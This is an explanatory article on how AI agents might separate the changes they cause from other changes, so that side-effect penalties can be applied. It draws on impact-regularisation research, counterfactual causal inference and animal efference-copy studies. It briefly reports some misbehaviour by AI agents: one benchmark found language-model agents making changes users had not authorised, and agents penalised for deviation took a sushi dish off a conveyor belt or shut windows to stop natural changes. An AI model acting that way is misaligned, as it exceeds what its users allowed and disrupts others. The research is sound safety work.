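# How AI Agents Could Tell the Changes They Cause from Other Changes, for Measuring Their Impact

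## The problem of telling one's own effects from other changes

When an animal, person, robot or computer program acts, some of the changes that follow are results of the action, and others would have happened anyway. An agent's own effect is the difference between what happens given its action and what would have happened under a stated alternative, such as doing nothing. Designers want to discourage artificial agents from doing incidental damage, but they cannot fairly penalize an agent for damage without some way to establish that the agent caused it.

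Suppose a robot carries boxes across a room, and a vase stands on a low table beside the shortest route. A draught from the open window sometimes rocks the vase, and a person working in the room sometimes moves a chair, a cup or the vase itself. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a robot, a box and a vase to illustrate a problem with incentives. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over a vase in its path, because breaking the vase doesn't reduce its reward. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also has electrical sockets and painted walls, and it may not be feasible to list every kind of damage in advance.

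A designer who cannot list all the damage a robot might do might instead penalise every difference between the room and its starting state. The robot then also loses points for changes it did not cause, such as a person drinking their coffee or a draught blowing paper off the desk. It can avoid these penalties by moving the cup out of the person's reach or shutting the window. Amodei and colleagues predicted that such an agent would resist natural changes and the actions of others. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) calls this behaviour interference and demonstrates it in a small simulated restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, while the agent has an unrelated task that takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Penalties for departing from the starting state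 gave the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt, whereas an agent with no penalty left it there.

The opposite rule penalises the robot only for changes it predicted its own movements would cause, and attributes everything else to the draught or the person. Suppose the robot turns round with a long box, and the far end, which its model of its own movements leaves out, sweeps the vase off the table. The robot did not predict the fall, so it receives no penalty. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) argues that many side effects come from such gaps in an agent's model. It reports that a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and continued its cleaning cycle, smearing the mess around the house. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021), a robot pushes a box over a rug and dirties the rug because the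 designers left that effect out of its model. A rule that ignores unpredicted changes would leave all of this damage unpenalised. It would also penalise a robot with a poor model less than a robot with a good one, which would encourage poor models.

The designer wants to know whether the robot caused a change. Both rules instead use something easy to measure, which is change in one case and prediction in the other.

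### Agents, rewards and penalties

Most technical work on side effects uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from interaction to collect as much reward as it can over time. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* calls the learner and decision maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. At each step the environment is in some state, which includes every fact about it at that moment, such as where the boxes, the vase and the person are, and how hard the wind is blowing. The agent receives an observation, which may cover only part of the state, since the robot's camera cannot see past the box in its arms. It then chooses an action, such as rolling forward half a metre, according to a rule called its policy. The environment moves to a new state and returns a numerical reward.

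The gap between state and observation also causes trouble outside robotics. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in office software whose records change during use, independently of the agent's actions. In one task, a clinic session moves to a new location after the agent has read the old one. The language model Claude Opus 5 succeeded on none of 16 such tasks when the booking page displayed nothing further, on 2 when the page carried a reminder to check the source, and on 15 when it displayed the new location. Attribution was also difficult for the experimenters, who could count a wrong booking against the model only after ruling out that the change had happened at the wrong moment or that the update had never reached the agent.

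A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not require. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, gave an example on the podcast AXRP: an agent crossing a room does not need to break a vase in its way, because it can walk round it. Breaking eggs to make an omelette is part of the task. Amodei and colleagues argue for penalising side effects in general, even though some might be welcome, because people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a disruption is more likely to make things worse than better.

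*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models as software agents on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the model made a change that the user had not authorised. The figure was 12.8% among runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous requests account for much of this, because the test counted any change made before a clarifying question as a violation. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The benchmark measured whether changes were authorised, not whether they were harmful. Attribution was easy because the benchmark used the log of the model's own tool calls to identify its changes. Someone who looks only at a calendar that colleagues are also editing has no such log to separate the agent's changes from theirs.

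An impact penalty is a term that the designer subtracts from the agent's reward in proportion to the change attributed to the agent. To compute it, the designer needs a baseline, the state of the world with which to compare the actual one. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent receives at each step

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows action $a_t$, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far the actual state deviates from the baseline, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the deviation counts. Suppose, for illustration, that delivering a box earns 10 points, the detour round the vase costs 1 point in lost time, and a broken vase counts as a deviation of 5. With $\beta = 1$ the shortcut through the vase yields 5 points and the detour 9, so the robot goes round. With $\beta = 0.1$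 the shortcut yields 9.5 and the vase is gone.

Most published proposals fit this general form, according to Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. The blanket rule fits it too, with the room's starting state as the baseline. The choice of baseline, $s'$, therefore matters a good deal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that a common choice is a scenario in which the agent takes no action. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that an agent needs a world model as well as a baseline and a measure, because it has to predict what its action will do before it can compare the result with the baseline.

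### What happened and what would have happened

If the robot broke the vase, then the robot moved, the vase broke, and the vase would have stayed whole if the robot had done something else. The events that would have happened in that alternative case are the counterfactual. Comparing them with the actual events gives four possible results, because the vase can break or stay whole in each.

| The robot carries the box past | Had the robot stood still | The robot's own effect on the vase |
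|---|---|---|
| The vase breaks | The vase stays whole | The robot broke it |
| The vase breaks | The draught breaks the vase | None |
| The vase stays whole | The draught breaks the vase | The robot saved it |
| The vase stays whole | The vase stays whole | None |

An agent's effects can include preventing a change, so they are not simply a subset of the visible changes. The robot's box happened to block the draught and kept the vase from falling, but a camera would have recorded no change to the vase. A method that begins by listing what changed in the room will therefore miss some of the robot's effects.

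The statistician Paul Holland put the comparison into symbols, building on earlier work by Donald Rubin. In the notation of Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, $Y_t(u)$ is the outcome for a unit $u$ (here, the vase on this particular morning) if it undergoes treatment $t$, and $Y_c(u)$ is the outcome for the same unit under the alternative $c$. The causal effect of $t$ is

$$Y_t(u) - Y_c(u).$$

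An effect is therefore always relative to an alternative. The robot's shortcut may have a large effect compared with standing still and none compared with another route that also clips the table. Nobody can observe an effect on a single unit, because only one of the two outcomes occurs. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In his example, someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on will feel sure of having caused it, but should lose that confidence if the light had already been going on and off by itself for some minutes. The draught is a similar reason to doubt that the robot affected the vase.

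Holland describes two ways around the problem. One is to assume stability. If the vase stood undisturbed for an hour while the robot was idle, it would presumably have stood for another minute. The other is to average. Suppose the robot crosses the room on a hundred randomly chosen occasions and stays put on a hundred others. If the vase falls on 12 of the crossings and 10 of the idle occasions, crossing adds about two falls per hundred. Both methods need assumptions that usually can't be tested, and the average also doesn't show whether the robot caused a particular fall. Krakovna raised a version of this difficulty on AXRP. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person walks in and eats the sushi. If the person was going to walk in, the agent should leave the sushi for them; if not, destroying it is still a side effect. The agent's action should be compared with what would have happened on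 this occasion, but an average over possible occasions combines the two cases. Researchers can rerun a simulation with the same random numbers, but they can't rerun a real event such as a gust of wind, and Krakovna had no satisfying answer for the real world.

The alternative to an agent's action can be hard to define. A simulated agent usually has a null action, which is designated as doing nothing. But as Amodei and colleagues point out, a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box is not being passive. A self-driving car that does nothing on a motorway will probably crash. It is also hard to decide how far to follow an action's consequences. Naiff and Goel note that lifting a finger can eventually alter the weather, and Lindner and colleagues observe that in chaotic surroundings a penalty on every such difference would discourage nearly all action. Any usable measure has to be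 limited to effects that are reasonably predictable and that somebody cares about.

A machine can't observe the missing outcome, so it has to estimate it, and researchers now train models to do this. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) subtracts the future expected under a reference from the future expected after a given action. The difference is positive for events the action makes more likely and negative for events it makes less likely, so the saved vase would show up as a negative value for breakage. *Look Back* (2026) uses a model of how observations would have differed under other actions to separate the effects of an agent's actions from luck. Its learning method is unbiased if the model's predictions are exact; otherwise, the size of the model's error bounds the bias.

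### Sensation, causation and responsibility

"I did that" can mean that the speaker caused a sensation, caused an event in the world, or accepts the blame for something. A robot can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

Whether a robot's own movement produced a sensation is a different question from whether its action changed the world. When the robot turns its head, the movement shifts the whole camera image, though nothing else in the room has moved. When the far end of a box it is carrying knocks a vase off a table behind it, the world has changed, but the robot may have sensed nothing.

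An agent's responsibility for a result depends on more than the causal comparison. Suppose the robot knocks the vase down one second before a gust would have toppled it anyway. A minute later, the room is the same as if the robot had stood still, because the vase is in pieces either way. Most people would still say that the robot broke it. Or suppose the person slid the vase into the robot's path when it was too late for the robot to stop. The robot's movement made a difference, but much of the blame seems to lie with the person, and responsibility may well come in degrees.

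Animals have a mechanism that seems well suited to telling the sensations they cause from other sensations. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes how, when an animal moves, its sensory systems receive a copy of the motor command, or a prediction of the sensations it should produce, and use it to weaken the expected input. What remains is more likely to come from outside. Because the animal has direct access to its own commands, a process that compares predicted with actual sensation (a comparator) can use them at every moment. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that such circuits may also contribute to the sense of agency, a person's experience of causing an action and, through it, events in the world. They add that such insights are not central to current AI development, and that nobody yet knows which parts of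 the biology are essential.

Whether the mechanism extends any further needs testing. Predicting what the robot will sense after it moves does not tell it what would have happened had it stayed still, and it needs to know that to work out which changes in the world it caused. Evidence from humans also gives reason for caution. *Forced Yet Free* (2026), a paper on how magicians steer people's choices, argues that the experience of agency depends not only on prediction error but also on how easily the choice came, whether the goal was met and how plausible a causal story seems. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) separates an unreflective feeling of control from a later, conscious judgement about causality or responsibility, and reports that the two seem to rest on different brain processes. If so, a robot could predict its own camera image perfectly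 and still need another way to find out what happened to the vase.

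## How animals predict and subtract the effects of their own movements

A receptor in the skin, the eye or the inner ear responds to a stimulus in the same way whatever produced it. Wilkins and Stathis (2023), in *Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing*, take an example from the German physiologist Erich von Holst. The same receptors in a person's skin and joints respond when the person shakes a tree branch and when they rest a hand on a branch that the wind is shaking. Von Holst used the term reafference for sensory change caused by the person's own action, such as shaking the branch, and exafference for sensory change from any other source, such as the wind.

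The receptors cannot separate reafference from exafference, so this has to happen further inside the nervous system, using the command sent to the muscles, which the receptors do not receive.

### The comparison step by step

People make about three rapid eye movements a second, and each one sweeps the whole image across the retina. Suppose an eye turns 10 degrees to the right.

1. Motor centres in the brain send a command to the eye muscles to turn the eye 10 degrees right.
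2. A copy of this command, the efference copy, goes to the parts of the brain that process vision.
3. A forward model, which predicts the next sensation from the current one and the command, converts the copy into a predicted sensation. If the eye turns 10 degrees right in a still room, the image should shift 10 degrees left.
4. The eye turns, and the retina registers the actual shift, which is 13 degrees left.
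5. A comparator subtracts the predicted shift from the actual one. The remaining 3 degrees count as movement in the world.

In symbols, with $o$ for the observed change, $\hat r$ for the predicted reafference and $\hat e$ for the estimated exafference,

$$\hat e = o - \hat r = 13 - 10 = 3.$$

If nothing in the room moves and the prediction is right, the difference is zero. *Visual Stability and the Motion Aftereffect* gives this as a possible reason the world looks steady while the eyes jump.

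The result is only as good as the prediction. If the observed change is the sum of the true reafference $r$ and the true exafference $e$, then

$$\hat e = e + (r - \hat r),$$

and any error in the forward model turns up as apparent movement in the world. Suppose the eye muscles are tired and the eye turns only 9 degrees, while the forward model still predicts a shift of 10. The scene again moves by 3 degrees, the retina registers 12, and the comparator assigns 2 degrees to the world instead of 3.

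Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist who first proposed that the brain uses its eye-movement commands in this way, found a simple case in which the method fails. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* recounts that when he pressed on his eyelid, the world seemed to move. His finger had moved the eye without any command to the eye muscles, so the predicted shift in the image was zero, and his brain attributed the whole shift to movement in the world even though he had caused it himself. His brain had also sent a command to the finger, but apparently nothing converted that command into a prediction about the image. The mechanism can only subtract effects that its forward model predicts from the commands it receives.

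In 1900 the physiologist Charles Sherrington proposed a rival to Helmholtz's theory. He argued that muscles sense their own movements, so the brain could get the information from them and would not need to copy its commands. This feedback might well explain why sensations change during movement. Fukutomi and Carlson (2020), in *A History of Corollary Discharge*, describe how experimenters tell the two explanations apart. Experimenters can move the body part themselves, which produces feedback without a command. They can also paralyse the muscles with a drug and record the outgoing commands with electrodes. The muscles then produce no movement feedback, so any sensory change that still accompanies a command must come from a copy of it.

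### Flies, fish and monkeys

In 1950 von Holst and his colleague Horst Mittelstaedt published the theory in its modern form, with an experiment on flies. A fly inside a rotating striped cylinder turns to follow the stripes, a reflex that keeps it steady if the wind blows it off course. When the fly turns voluntarily, the stripes sweep across its eyes in much the same way, yet the reflex does not turn it back. The reflex might switch off during voluntary movement, or the fly's nervous system might predict the sweep and subtract it.

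To decide between these explanations, von Holst and Mittelstaedt rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees about its long axis and fixed it there with wax. This swapped left and right in the fly's view. Once the fly began to move in either direction, it circled continuously. If the reflex switched off during voluntary turns, the swap should not have affected them. *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* reports that the fly moved almost normally in darkness, so the wax and the twisted neck did not cause the circling.

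Subtraction explains the circling. When a normal fly turns 10 degrees left, the image moves 10 degrees right, the prediction is also 10 degrees right, and the difference is zero. With the head upside down, the same turn moves the image 10 degrees left. The prediction is still 10 degrees right, so the difference is 20 degrees left, twice the image's actual movement. The reflex then turns the fly further left to follow this apparent motion, which moves the image further left, so the fly keeps circling.

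Roger Sperry, working independently in the United States, published a similar result the same year. When he rotated one eye of a swellfish and covered the other with foil, the fish swam in circles. He then removed different parts of the brain. The circling stopped only when he removed the part of the optic tectum, a visual centre in the midbrain, that received input from the rotated eye. Sperry called the internal signal a corollary discharge. Many researchers use this term interchangeably with efference copy, but Fukutomi and Carlson use efference copy for a signal that subtracts predictable input and corollary discharge for any motor-related signal that affects sensory processing.

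We need the wider term because many animals mute a sense during movement without subtracting anything precise. A male cricket's song exceeds 100 decibels at the source. James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig found a single nerve cell that dampens the cricket's hearing in time with its wing strokes. Activating the cell reduced the auditory neurons' responses, and silencing it removed the dampening during song. This muting protects the ear but also weakens the response to outside sounds that arrive at the same moment. There is some evidence of silencing in flies too. In an abstract for the *25th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2016), Anmo Kim and colleagues describe motor-related signals that silence a neuron of the stabilising reflex while a tethered fruit fly makes rapid turns.

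The clearest case of learned subtraction comes from African electric fish called mormyrids, which emit brief electric pulses from an organ near the tail. They also have receptors that detect the much weaker electric fields of the worms and insects they eat. Each pulse the fish emits sets off these receptors for about 100 milliseconds according to Fukutomi and Carlson, and about 200 according to *Generalization of learned responses in the mormyrid electrosensory lobe*. If the fish muted the receptors for that long after each pulse, it would miss prey.

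Curtis Bell studied how the fish solves this problem. He paralysed a fish with curare, which silenced its electric organ, but its nervous system kept issuing the command to discharge. Bell recorded that command near the tail and used it to trigger an artificial electric pulse. At first, a neuron in the fish's electrosensory lobe responded to the pulse with a pause in firing and then a burst. After several minutes of pairing, this response was much smaller. When Bell then switched the pulse off, the command alone, which had produced no response before the pairing, produced one shaped roughly like the original turned upside down. Researchers call this a negative image. It adds to the incoming signal, cancelling the expected part and leaving the rest. The negative image faded as the command continued without the pulse.

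Feedback from the fish's body cannot explain the result, because the fish was paralysed and its electric organ was silent. Bell's experiment also suggests how a forward model forms. The neuron came to cancel a pulse from laboratory equipment because the pulse arrived at a fixed time after each command. The fish needed no built-in knowledge about its electric organ for this.

Monkeys do something comparable with the sense of balance. When the head turns, fluid in the canals of the inner ear bends hair cells in the same way whether the monkey or an experimenter turns the head. *Vestibular and Multi-Sensory Influences Upon Self-Motion Perception* reports that the nerve fibres from the canals also respond identically in the two cases. Neurons at the next stage, in the vestibular nuclei of the brainstem, respond much less to movements the monkey makes itself. *Neural substrates of perception in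 the vestibular thalamus during natural self-motion* reports that if an experimenter moves the monkey while it is turning its own head, these neurons respond mainly to the movement the experimenter added. That added movement corresponds to the 3 degrees in the eye example.

Part of the prediction seems to come from the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that receives motor and sensory signals. The paper *Cerebellar Purkinje cells combine sensory and motor information* recorded from neurons there in two macaques, both when the animals turned towards a target and when an apparatus moved them along similar paths. It found cells that combine the two kinds of signal to predict the sensory results of active movement.

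Researchers agree less on what the reduced brainstem response represents. *A unified internal model theory to resolve the paradox* describes the competing interpretations. Roy and Cullen took the remaining activity to be a signal of passive motion, and found that the cancellation depends on whether feedback from the neck matches its predicted value. Brooks and Cullen later interpreted the activity as prediction error. The difference matters for attribution because a prediction error also occurs when the animal's own movement goes wrong. In an earlier experiment, Roy and Cullen let a monkey rotate its whole body by turning a steering wheel. As with Helmholtz's finger, the monkey caused the effect in an unusual way, and the neurons responded to the rotation with no sign of cancellation.

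### Touching oneself

Few people can tickle themselves, and experimenters have used machines since the 1970s to find out why. Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues built a tickling device that the participant could move, that another person could move, or that could carry the participant's hand along passively. *Tickle me, I think I might be dreaming!* summarises the result: participants found the touch least ticklish when they moved the device themselves, most ticklish when someone else moved it, and in between when it carried their hand along. Feedback from the moving hand therefore seems to account for some of the reduction in ticklishness, and the motor command for the rest.

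Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (1998), in *Central cancellation of self-produced tickle sensation*, scanned participants' brains while a device stroked their left palm twice a second. Either the participant, using the right hand, or the experimenter moved the device. Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999), in *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*, used two robots. The participant moved the arm of one robot with the left hand, and the other robot reproduced the movement on the right palm. Participants rated this touch as less tickly, less intense and less pleasant than the same touch from a robot acting alone. When the experimenters delayed the touch after the movement, it felt more tickly. The participants still caused the touch, but it no longer arrived when the forward model predicted.

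People can learn to expect a delay between their own movement and the touch it produces. In *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, a robot copied the movement of the participant's right hand onto the left forearm, once immediately and once after 150 milliseconds. The participant then judged which touch was more ticklish. After exposure to the delay, participants chose the delayed touch less often. The psychologist Richard Held had anticipated this kind of adjustment. *Rediscovering Richard Held* explains that he extended von Holst's scheme with a memory that stores commands together with the sensations that accompanied them, so that a command retrieves a prediction from past experience.

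Researchers call the weakening of self-produced sensations sensory attenuation, and can measure it more exactly with force than with tickling. In a force-matching task, a motor presses a lever onto the participant's left index finger, and the participant then tries to reproduce the force. People who press on the finger with their other hand press too hard, as though their own touch felt weaker. People who use a slider to control the motor come much closer to the right force. *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor predictions accounts for excess variability* (Valè, Tomić and colleagues, 2025) compares the two conditions in new and existing data. In one dataset, of 117 people after exclusions, a force made directly felt about 38% weaker than the same force made with the slider.

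Valè and colleagues also asked whether the brain subtracts a fixed amount from the felt force of self-touch or divides it by a fixed factor. Suppose a person must press with 1.6 newtons to match a slider force of 1 newton. If the brain subtracts 0.6 newtons, matching 2 newtons should take 2.6 newtons. If it divides by 1.6, matching 2 newtons should take 3.2 newtons. Division fitted the data better, so the equation $\hat e = o - \hat r$, which describes the fish's negative image quite well, is only an approximation for human touch. People still feel their own touch when the prediction is right, even if the touch is light.

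### Whether prediction causes the weakening

Some researchers doubt that motor prediction causes sensory attenuation. An active finger is less sensitive to touch, and muscle activity in one hand may dull sensation in the other without any prediction. Valè and colleagues tested this with data from an experiment in which an apparatus touched participants with half, the same, or double the force of their own press. If activity in the pressing finger caused the dulling, it should have been weaker when a light press produced a strong touch. The estimated attenuation factor barely changed, at 1.18, 1.20 and 1.19. They also found that people's forces varied more from trial to trial when they pressed directly, even at the same average force, which is what a noisy prediction would produce.

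Timing is another difficulty. People usually know when their own touch will arrive, and knowing this can weaken the response to an external stimulus too. Many older experiments did not control for it. Job, Andersen and colleagues (2026) did so in *Motor Prediction Reduces Beta-Band Power and Enhances Cerebellar–Somatosensory Connectivity before Self-Touch*. They recorded the brain's magnetic fields in 24 people who tapped a lever with the right index finger, which triggered a puff of pressure on the left index finger. In the self-touch condition, the lever was directly above the left finger, as if the person were pressing on it through an object. In the misaligned condition, the lever was 25 centimetres to the right. The tap, the touch and the person's control over the timing were the same in both conditions.

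The early response of the touch-processing cortex was weaker in self-touch than in the misaligned condition, and people also felt the touch as weaker. The two conditions already differed before the touch arrived, which matters more for the predictive account. In the half second before the touch, signals from the cerebellum had a stronger statistical influence on the touch cortex in self-touch. Movement alone is an unlikely explanation, because Job and colleagues had subtracted the activity from matching blocks in which the tap produced no touch. They measured influence with Granger causality, which tests whether past activity in one area helps to predict activity in another. This gives weaker evidence than an experiment that interferes with the cerebellum.

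Some results do not fit the predictive account neatly. In *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression*, people who touched themselves while someone else tickled them rated the tickling as less ticklish than usual and took longer to laugh or cry out. Under the predictive account, the other person's touch should have kept its full strength because it was unpredicted, so the study proposes a more general inhibition during self-touch. Researchers also disagree about whether action weakens or sharpens the perception of expected touch. *Action does not enhance but attenuates predicted touch* concludes that action weakens it. The review *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* (Nezu, Fujino and colleagues, 2026) concludes that prediction contributes to attenuation, but that expectation and later interpretation may contribute too. It warns against treating attenuation as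 a single process or a fully specific marker.

That warning seems right, and there is a further reason to heed it when attributing effects. Participants who moved a slider caused the force on their finger just as surely as those who pressed directly, and so did participants in Job and colleagues' misaligned condition. Yet in both cases the touch felt stronger than an ordinary self-touch. Attenuation appears to depend on how closely a sensation fits a familiar relation between a movement and the body, and people can cause many effects that don't fit that relation.

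### From subtraction to a sense of authorship

The comparison is also used to explain why people feel that they control their own actions, but it began as part of a theory of motor control. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* (Moore, 2016) describes that theory. A person reaching for a cup starts with a desired state, the hand at the cup. The motor system issues a command, the arm moves, and sensory feedback shows where the hand is. If the hand is off target, the system issues a corrected command. This works but is slow, because the system can't correct an error until it has happened and the feedback has arrived.

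A forward model speeds this up by using the efference copy to predict where the hand will be. The motor system can compare this predicted state with the desired one and correct the command before the movement goes wrong. Once feedback arrives, the nervous system can also compare the predicted state with the actual one, which lets it discount the reafference and, over time, improve the forward model.

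The psychologist Chris Frith, one of the researchers in the tickling experiments, used the comparison of predicted and actual states to explain the sense of agency. A person feels like the author of a movement when the two states match, and that feeling weakens or disappears when they don't. Frith still regarded motor control as the main purpose of the comparison, according to *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action*.

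The idea that corollary discharge, which steadies vision and suppresses reflexes, might also help people know which actions are theirs came partly from psychiatry. Whitford and Ford (2026), in *A primer on corollary discharges*, trace it to Irwin Feinberg, who suggested in 1978 that a failure of corollary discharge might underlie the blurred boundary between self and world in schizophrenia. If a person's brain fails to predict the results of their own actions, those results will seem to come from somewhere else.

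Speech involves both uses at once. Whitford and Ford describe experiments in which people repeat a simple syllable such as "ah" while researchers record the activity of the auditory cortex. The response is smaller when people hear themselves speak than when they listen to a recording of the same sounds. The response doesn't shrink in this way if the researchers distort the speaker's voice as they speak, so the prediction must include something about how the voice should sound. In the circuit that Whitford and Ford sketch, a match between the prediction and the sound both dampens the response and marks the sound as self-generated.

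Welniarz, Worbe and Gallea (2021), in *The Forward Model*, propose that the cerebellum computes the mismatch between predicted and actual results and sends it to different areas of the cortex, which use it for motor control, sensory attenuation and the sense of agency. They give the example of someone writing carefully between two narrow lines when a neighbour bumps into them. The pen goes astray, so the result differs from the prediction. The same mismatch signal would help the writer to correct the hand's movement and to sense that they were not responsible for the stray mark.

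The two uses can still give different answers from the same numbers. In the eye example, subtraction attributes 10 degrees of the 13-degree shift to the eye movement and 3 to the world. On Frith's account, the 3-degree mismatch weakens the feeling of having caused the shift, although the eye movement produced most of it. A difference of zero is also ambiguous, because it occurs both when the eye turns 10 degrees and the image shifts exactly as predicted, and when the eye and the room are still and there is no action to have caused anything. A comparator that outputs only the difference cannot distinguish these cases, so the sense of agency must depend on some further signal, such as the motor command.

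## Why a correct prediction does not show who caused a change

Developmental psychologists and roboticists have often taken a match between predicted and actual sensation as a sign that an infant or a robot has a sense of agency. Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius (2019) argue in *A match does not make a sense* that a match cannot produce a sense of agency by itself, even if the mechanism that compares the two sensations (the comparator) works perfectly.

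They ask only what a system would have to represent, and set aside the feeling of agency because it is unclear whether a machine could have one.

1. A system with a sense of agency must represent that its action $a$ caused an event $e$.
2. To do so, it must represent the event, the action as its own, $\text{mine}(a)$, and the causal relation, $\text{cause}(a, e)$.
3. A match represents at most that two things are the same, $\text{equal}(\text{prediction}, \text{observation})$.
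4. This equality leaves open whose action it was and whether the action caused the event.
5. The system therefore needs a further process to get from the match to the representation that its own action caused the event.

The third premise may assume too much, because a comparator could sort signals into two groups without representing the equality in any form that the rest of the system can use. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues borrow an example from the psychologist Jean Mandler, in which a factory machine can separate nuts from bolts by shape without having a concept of either.

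### A robot that sorts sounds

A robot's motors make noise that can drown out sounds the robot needs to hear. *Embodiment Enables Non-Predictive Ways of Coping with Self-Caused Sensory Stimuli* (2022) describes cancelling this noise as the straightforward engineering solution. In 2016 Guido Schillaci and colleagues gave a robot a forward model that predicted the noise from motor commands and joint positions. Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner (2019), in *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures*, report that the system weakened the noise more when the robot moved than when it stood still and listened to a simulated moving robot. When it stood still, its commands and joint positions did not match the sound, so the prediction errors were larger. Schillaci and colleagues suggested that such errors might let a robot distinguish its own actions from those of others.

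Zaadnoordijk and colleagues consider three possible answers to how the robot would know that the matching sounds were its own. The first is that it does not know: it sorts the sounds into two groups, which the researchers think of as "self" and "other". The second is that the researchers have programmed those labels into the robot, but it still has no representation of its motors causing the noise. The third is that the robot infers from the match that its own earlier action caused the sound, and represents itself as a distinct thing in the world. Only in the third case could the robot have a sense of agency, which would come from that inference.

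A simulation gives the argument some support. In *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026) trained a small neural network to predict a four-channel signal in which one channel changed with the network's actions. The network's predictions compensated for its actions, but a simple classifier reading its internal state detected only 12.3% of the moments shortly after an action had ended. Adding a running trace of recent action to the network's input raised this to 56.5%. Ye concludes that using an action in prediction and representing it in a readable form are separate capabilities. However, the network's loss of information about an action after it ended may explain part of the result, because in a related experiment a classifier could tell with 95.3% accuracy whether the network was acting at that moment.

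A designer who wants to measure a robot's impact may not care whether the robot has a concept of itself. If matches occurred for all of the robot's effects and for no other changes, the designer could attach the labels and they would be correct. The argument about representation doesn't rule this out, so we need cases in which the comparator sorts changes wrongly.

### Four kinds of change

A comparator that credits an agent with exactly the changes the agent predicted will wrongly include changes the agent predicted but did not cause, and will miss changes the agent caused but did not predict.

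| Kind of change | Example | The comparator's answer | Actual cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted and self-caused | The robot turns its head, and the camera image shifts as expected | The robot | The robot |
| Predicted and external | A clock ticks every second, or gravity pulls on the robot's body | The robot | The clock or gravity |
| Unpredicted and self-caused | The far end of a long box sweeps a vase off the table | The outside world | The robot |
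| Unpredicted and external | A gust blows paper off the desk | The outside world | The gust |

The clock is a problem because a forward model uses the current observation as well as the action, so it will learn anything regular enough to predict, including the ticks. As before, let the observed change be $o = r + e$, the agent's own contribution plus everything else. If the model has learned to predict a part $\tilde r$ of the first and a part $\tilde e$ of the second, the comparator is left with

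$$o - (\tilde r + \tilde e) = (r - \tilde r) + (e - \tilde e).$$

The first bracket contains the agent's effects that the model missed, and the second contains outside changes that the model could not predict. The comparator attributes both to the world, and attributes everything the model predicted to the agent. It therefore separates changes by whether the model predicted them, which is the same as separating them by cause only if the model predicts all of the agent's effects and nothing else.

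In the earlier example of the moving eye, if the scene had moved by 3 degrees during every eye movement the model learned from, the model would predict the full 13-degree shift. The difference between the predicted and actual shifts would be zero, so the comparator would attribute the whole shift to the eye.

Some robotics research deliberately relies on predictability. In *Self-supervised Body Image Acquisition Using a Deep Neural Network for Sensorimotor Prediction*, Laflaquière and Hafner (2019) assume that an agent's body produces more consistent sensations than its surroundings do, so the agent can learn what its body looks like from the part of its experience it can predict. This assumption is reasonable in a room where people come and go, but less reasonable for gravity or a clock, which may well be more consistent than the robot's own joints.

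### A walking robot and a robot that watches its arm

A small two-legged robot called RunBot shows both errors. *Using efference copy and a forward internal model for adaptive biped walking* (Schröder-Schetelig, Manoonpong and Wörgötter, 2010) describes the robot, which walks in a circle on the end of a boom. An accelerometer measures its forward acceleration, and a neural network predicts the next reading from copies of eight motor signals and the angles of the four leg joints. The controller subtracts the prediction from the actual reading and uses the difference to lean a weight on the robot's upper body forwards or backwards.

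The network learned from ten walks on a level floor. The researchers then sent RunBot up a track whose slope increased in stages to 3.7 degrees. The robot fell backwards in all 20 runs with the controller off, but reached the end in 90% of runs with the controller at its best setting. Subtracting the prediction clearly helped the robot walk.

The subtraction was much worse at identifying causes. Gravity acted on RunBot throughout its training, so the network learned the effects of gravity together with those of the leg movements. Wilkins and Stathis point out that the same robot would fail to steady itself on Mars. They object to the method in general because the choice of training environment determines which effects count as the agent's own.

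RunBot's upper body stayed in one position during training, so the network learned nothing about the effect of leaning. When the robot later leaned, the difference between measured and predicted acceleration included the effects of both the leaning and the slope. Schröder-Schetelig and colleagues left posture out on purpose. If the network had learned to predict the effects of several postures, the difference on a level floor would have been close to zero in all of them, and small random errors would have pushed the upper body into any position. The misattribution was useful for balance, but an impact penalty based on the same difference would have counted the robot's leaning as an effect of the ground.

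Other experiments have tested only the two easier kinds of change. In *A Deep Convolutional Neural Network Model for Sense of Agency*, Lang, Schillaci and Hafner (2018) had a humanoid Nao robot make 500 random arm movements in front of a plain blue background, and trained a network to predict the camera image from the joint angles and commands. They then recorded 20 new movements twice, once with the robot's arm alone and once with something else moving in view, such as a human hand. In all 20 trials, the average prediction error was higher when something else was moving, and in 18 it was significantly higher.

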